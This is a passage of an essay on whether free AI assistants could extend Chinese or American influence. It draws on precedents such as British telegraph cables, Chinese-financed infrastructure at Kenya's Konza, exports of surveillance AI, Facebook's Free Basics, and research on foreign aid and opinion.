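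An assistant's usefulness helps it reach people. A student who needs help with chemistry has a better reason to come back every week than someone who likes a foreign singer. But it isn't clear that the assistant's country of origin would get the credit. West German television made East Germans more content with East Germany. A free assistant that helps people in an authoritarian country find a doctor or fill in a form might similarly make them more content with their own government, whether the assistant is Chinese or American. Researchers who ask only whether users like China or America better would miss this effect.

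Outsiders can also monitor a broadcaster much more easily than a hosted AI assistant. Anyone with a receiver can record a broadcaster's programmes, and Britain and the United States both set up services to do this around the start of the Second World War. Mattingly and colleagues could examine more than 20,000 items from Chinese and American state media before they chose their videos. Nobody outside the company can collect an assistant's answers in the same way, because they appear in millions of private conversations. Auditors have to guess what people ask, and the company can change the model the day after an audit.

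Open weights partly solve this problem. Anyone who keeps a copy of a Qwen model can ask it new questions years later, which no one can do with an old news bulletin. But the copy won't show what users asked or what a local host's filter blocked. For hosted services, a university in Nairobi could ask the main assistants the same few hundred political questions in Swahili every week and publish the dated answers. Researchers would then have a partial record of how each assistant answered before an election, and could check whether its answers changed.

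## What building other countries' networks achieved

A government can also pay for another country's communications network without writing any of the messages it carries. Britain backed telegraph cables in the nineteenth century, and China has lent money for fibre lines, mobile networks and data centres in the twenty-first. Britain's control of cables let it block, redirect and read messages. There is much less evidence that paying for a network changes what its users think.

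### Telegraph cables

In 1892 Britain owned two-thirds of the world's submarine cables by length, almost all of it through private firms. Headrick and Griset (2001), in *Submarine Telegraph Cables*, credit the country's trade and shipping, but above all the government's subsidies and hidden support for the firms. In 1902 the governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand laid a cable across the Pacific, completing the "All-Red Route", a telegraph link around the world entirely in British hands.

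*How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (Tworek, 2016) argues that people at the time overestimated Britain's control over cables. Many cable companies with headquarters in London were multinational, often Anglo-American. British officials didn't run these companies, but they controlled landing rights, the permission to bring a cable ashore. In the late 1890s, after ten years of negotiations, they refused those rights to a German-American cable, which had to go through the Azores instead.

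In wartime the cables gave Britain more power. On 5 August 1914 a British ship cut five German cables in the English Channel, according to an article published by the US Department of Defense. *Zimmerman Telegram* (Cox, 2016) explains that the aim was to force German messages onto wireless or other routes where Britain could intercept them. As a result, Germany had to reach its Washington embassy through Sweden, over British-owned cables, according to a book review published by the CIA. Germany would have struggled to do the same to Britain. According to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, an enemy had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa.

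In January 1917 Britain intercepted a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The publication of this genuine German document turned many Americans against Germany, whereas years of sending telegrams over British cables had not made Americans pro-British. Headrick (1992) argues in *The Invisible Weapon* that telecommunication gives people "options, not orders". Indians could use a British cable to sell cotton or to organise against British rule.

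German officials worried about who controlled the cables and what news they carried. Newspapers in Germany's African colonies relied on the British agency Reuters, so in 1910 the German government helped pay for a German news service to South-West Africa, which sent 30 words a day. Heinrich Schnee, the governor of German East Africa, thought the German agency's news was so bad that it might as well send nothing, and he kept using Reuters despite its "British colour".

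The German government then tried to build its own network. During the First World War it secretly funded a Danish contractor's plan for wireless stations in China and promised him a bonus of 10,000 marks if he used them to spread German news. The contractor couldn't communicate safely with Germany and transferred the contract to a Japanese firm. Tworek's account suggests that Britain's position made its rivals willing to spend heavily on alternatives, even when they misunderstood how much Britain controlled.

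### Konza and the Digital Silk Road

The Digital Silk Road, which Beijing announced in 2015, is the digital part of China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Typically a Chinese state bank lends a foreign government money to pay a Chinese company such as Huawei. In Kenya, this lending began before 2015. AidData, a research lab that tracks Chinese finance, records a 2012 loan of 443.1 million yuan from the Export-Import Bank of China for a national fibre network and online government services. The bank later added 650 million yuan for the work, which Huawei carried out.

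Kenya's best-known project is at Konza, a planned technology city south-east of Nairobi. In April 2019 the same bank agreed to lend 1.225 billion yuan (about $170 million) at 2 percent interest, with no principal repayments for seven years. The loan pays for a contract Huawei signed in June 2017, according to AidData. The project includes a national data centre, a government cloud, a traffic system and a "safe city" surveillance system, according to Data Center Dynamics.

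The loan is a subsidy if Kenya would have paid more to borrow elsewhere. At 7 percent, for example, interest on the full amount would have been 61 million yuan a year higher. But the loan was tied to Huawei's contract, so an inflated contract price could have cancelled the saving. Kenya's Auditor-General questioned 4.4 billion shillings, about a quarter of the loan, that the bank had paid directly to Huawei without documents to justify the payments (Mwanaspoti's *Audit flags Sh4.4bn Konza smart city job payment*).

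The data centre now provides computing for Kenya's government. Huawei's technology also supports M-Pesa, the country's main mobile payment system, and teams on some Kenyan projects plan to use DeepSeek to combat telephone fraud, according to 张. Earlier Chinese projects have probably made it easier for Chinese AI companies to find partners in Kenya.

Chinese projects in Kenya have not kept others out. Techweez (2024) reports that an agreement with the Italian bank UniCredit financed $391 million of basic infrastructure at Konza, more than twice the Chinese loan, and that South Korea lent $80 million for a science institute. In August 2026 Konza's development authority signed an agreement with Amazon's cloud business for cloud services, training and an "outpost" on the site (Whitehead, *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement*, 2026). But Kenya doesn't always have another offer ready.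 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a data centre worth more than $1 billion in 2024, but it ran into problems with electricity supply and policy, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026).

### Who buys surveillance technology

Researchers have looked hardest at surveillance for signs that China exports its political system along with its technology. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which companies sold surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, to buyers in other countries. They started from the sources of a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report, searched company websites and news reports for more, and had people check the deals their software found.

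China had 250 export deals for surveillance AI and the United States had 215. China sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies and the United States to 57. Because some pairs of countries trade more of everything, the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots. On this measure, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For American companies, the difference was close to zero.

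Political unrest seems to increase demand for Chinese surveillance AI. In autocracies and weak democracies, a large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) raised the chance of a Chinese deal in the same year by about 7 percentage points, or by 9 to 10 in estimates that account for trends in each country and its trade. The margin of error is nearly as large as the effect, but purchases didn't rise in the years before the unrest, and the pattern didn't appear in mature democracies or among buyers of American surveillance AI.

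Among autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese systems in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Mature democracies that bought them showed no such decline. Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline probably both resulted from governments' efforts to tighten control, and they don't claim that the technology caused the decline. Their American figures support this reading, because autocracies and weak democracies that bought from the United States during unrest had a decline of similar size, though the estimate is less precise. If Chinese technology spread Chinese politics, American technology should have had a different effect.

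More worryingly, only one of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. But if those six transitions had been spread randomly among the 44 countries, the group that bought the most would have had one or none about 11 percent of the time.

Subsidies don't seem to explain which countries buy Chinese surveillance AI. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy it once the researchers accounted for their other trade with China. The researchers couldn't test for hidden export subsidies, and they knew the price of only about 5 percent of the deals. Their data also miss secret sales because they come largely from public announcements. Within those limits, the study is consistent with a simple explanation in which governments that want to watch their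 citizens look for a supplier and often find one in China.

### Free Basics

Facebook's Free Basics is the closest precedent for a free assistant because it gave people free access on the supplier's terms. Facebook launched it in Zambia in 2014 under the name Internet.org. Customers of a partner mobile operator could open Facebook and selected sites on subjects such as health, jobs and news without paying for data. They paid the usual price for the rest of the web. Other sites could apply to join, but they had to meet Facebook's technical rules, and their traffic passed through Facebook's servers.

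The service reached India in 2015 and caused a national argument. Opponents said Facebook would decide which parts of the internet poor people could see. Facebook replied that some access was better than none, and encouraged its users to send the regulator ready-made messages of support. On 8 February 2016, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India banned operators from charging different prices for data based on its content. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days.

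This decision might have kept poor Indians offline, but a new operator, Reliance Jio, launched that September with months of free data for the whole internet, and prices fell sharply across the industry. The ban therefore harmed Indian users less than Facebook's argument implied. It might have done more harm in a country without a new operator like Jio.

Studies suggest that such offers brought fewer people online than their supporters hoped. In 2016 the Alliance for Affordable Internet, which campaigns for cheaper access, published a survey of mobile internet users in eight countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and India. The survey covered all plans that make certain sites free, not just Free Basics. About 88 percent of the people who had used such a plan had been online before. If access had to be limited, 82 percent preferred the whole internet for a limited time or amount of data to unlimited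 use of a few sites.

In 2017, the citizen-media network Global Voices tested Free Basics in six countries, including Kenya, Ghana and Pakistan. Its researchers found few local services, gaps in language coverage and a lot of content from American companies. They reviewed the app but didn't survey its users. Neither project measured political opinions, so we don't know whether seeing only the free sites changed people's views.

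India's rule applies to the price of data, so it probably doesn't stop Jio from giving customers a free Google AI plan. The old objection still partly applies, since a student with one free assistant gets one company's choice of information. The assistant is harder to judge in one respect, because it can leave out a subject without any sign, whereas Free Basics users saw a prompt to pay when they tried to leave the free sites.

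### Aid, language classes and opinion

Researchers studying foreign aid have measured opinions much more directly. In *Foreign Aid and Soft Power*, Blair, Marty and Roessler (2021) combined surveys from 38 African countries with records of Chinese and American aid projects. Donors may choose places that already like them, so comparing places with and without aid could mislead. The researchers instead compared people near existing projects with people near sites that would get one later. For example, if 60 percent of people near future sites liked the donor and 63 percent of people near existing projects did, the estimated effect would be 3 percentage points.

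Chinese aid did not increase support for China and may have reduced it. Chinese aid increased support for Britain, France and other former colonial powers, perhaps because disappointing projects made older partners look better. American aid appeared to increase support for the United States and for liberal democratic values, such as the belief that elections matter. Chinese aid did not weaken those values and may have strengthened them.

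This result is evidence against the idea that Chinese money spreads Chinese political values, and it is fairly encouraging for American aid. But the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency, in 2025, so the result describes a programme that has largely ended. It also covers many kinds of aid, and a clinic with an American flag on the door gives people a clearer reason to be grateful than an imported language model does.

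Other analyses of African surveys, by contrast, associate Chinese aid and investment with better views of China, and find that complaints come mainly from trade, for instance in poor-quality goods. Blair and colleagues provide better evidence on aid because their comparison with future sites addresses the possibility that China picks places that are already friendly to it.

A Brookings article reports that Africans who live near American investment projects attribute more influence to the United States and less to China, and that the reverse is true near Chinese projects. Where both countries invest, the effects cancel out. The article warns that people can see a country as influential without liking it, and that investment can damage the investor's reputation. War on the Rocks' *The Eagle and the Dragon in Africa* found that in some cases China's potential influence seemed to come more from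 personal contacts than from debt, trade or investment.

Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture, are one test of that kind of contact. Local universities usually host the institutes, and China sends teachers and helps pay the costs. Africa's first opened at the University of Nairobi in 2005. In 2019 Samuel Brazys and Alexander Dukalskis compared the tone of news reports from different places and found that coverage of China was more favourable near active institutes. Their study measured what the media published, and readers may have reacted differently. Surveys of students alone can't show whether the institutes improve opinions of China, because people who sign up for Chinese classes are likely to be interested in the country already.

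The institutes' rules caused trouble in some host countries, where universities could respond by closing the institutes. McMaster University in Canada closed its institute in 2013 after a teacher said her contract had banned her from practising Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing persecutes. In the United States, Congress restricted some funding for universities that hosted institutes, and the number of institutes there fell from about 100 in 2019 to fewer than five by 2023.

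### Do rules follow the technology?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that many governments have welcomed Chinese technology along with its regulatory standards, and that authoritarian governments also wanted the surveillance tools. Global Voices' *DeepSeek and the digital battleground* cites both Bradford and the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens, who cautions that researchers still know too little about the effects on democracy and civil liberties. Basu observes that internet shutdowns and blocking have spread to countries as different as Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia. He attributes this mainly to domestic politics, not to blind copying of China.

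Vietnam provides the strongest evidence that countries copied China's internet rules. In 2018 it passed a cybersecurity law that closely resembles China's, a year after Vietnamese officials attended Chinese training on managing the internet, as Freedom House reported at the time. But Vietnam was already a one-party state with strict controls on speech. It also adopted the rules without depending on Chinese networks, since its largest mobile operator, the military-owned Viettel, avoided Huawei when it began building its 5G network.

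Kenya, by contrast, signed the Konza loan and seven months later passed a data protection law modelled on the European Union's, though Europe had not built the data centre. European rules spread partly because companies that serve European customers have to follow them anyway, and partly because other governments find them a convenient model.

AI laws show a similar pattern so far. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed AI laws in late 2025 that sort systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. Kazakhstan later became a founding member of WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation, so a country can join without copying China's chatbot rules. Most members have had little time to write new laws since WAICO was founded in July 2026, and they could still move closer to China's approach.

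Washington has had more success with rules about security. G42, Microsoft's partner in Kenya, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as it sought American chips and a $1.5 billion investment that Microsoft announced in 2024. American officials could insist because G42 had no equally good source of advanced chips. The rule concerned suppliers and security, and did not cover how G42's models discussed politics. Officials who run Washington's AI export programme may likewise find rules on equipment much easier to export than opinions.

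### Dependence, data, standards and opinion in AI

The strongest evidence from these precedents is about dependence. A country that uses a hosted assistant is in roughly the position of Germany in 1914, since another government can disrupt the service. Low prices can increase this dependence by removing competitors. Headrick and Griset report that when a French company began competing in the Atlantic, the Anglo-American cable company cut its rates by 50 and then 84 percent, until the French company was close to bankruptcy and joined its cartel. Open weights reduce the dependence, though a local host may still need foreign chips.

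Suppliers' access to data also has precedents, and an assistant could reveal more than a telegraph cable because users may tell it about their illnesses, business plans and quarrels with the government. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had paid for and built, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. Users' own governments can also be a danger. Beraja and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei technicians helped governments in Uganda and Zambia spy on their opponents, which Huawei denied. If the report is right, the African governments chose the targets. Hosting an assistant locally keeps conversations from the Chinese and American governments, but the ministry that hosts it might read them.

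The record on technical standards is mixed. Semafor reported that Chinese companies helped shape international standards for facial recognition. But the UN telecommunications agency never adopted New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols that Huawei and its partners proposed in 2019, and Western governments and internet engineers objected to it. In AI, the most widely copied format for connecting software to a model came from OpenAI. DeepSeek supports it, so developers can switch from an American model to a Chinese one with little new code. The format spread without government help because developers found it useful, and it has made them less dependent on OpenAI.

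The precedents offer the least support for a sponsor's hope of changing public opinion. Chinese aid doesn't reliably make Africans like China, and nobody has shown that users of a Chinese-built network adopt Chinese political views. But an assistant writes its own answers, whereas a network carries messages that other people write, so experiments with chatbots and foreign broadcasts are a better guide to the effect of those answers than telegraph cables or Konza. A Kenyan ministry could use Huawei's data centre to run a model from Google, Alibaba or Switzerland, and citizens who asked about politics would get that model's answers.
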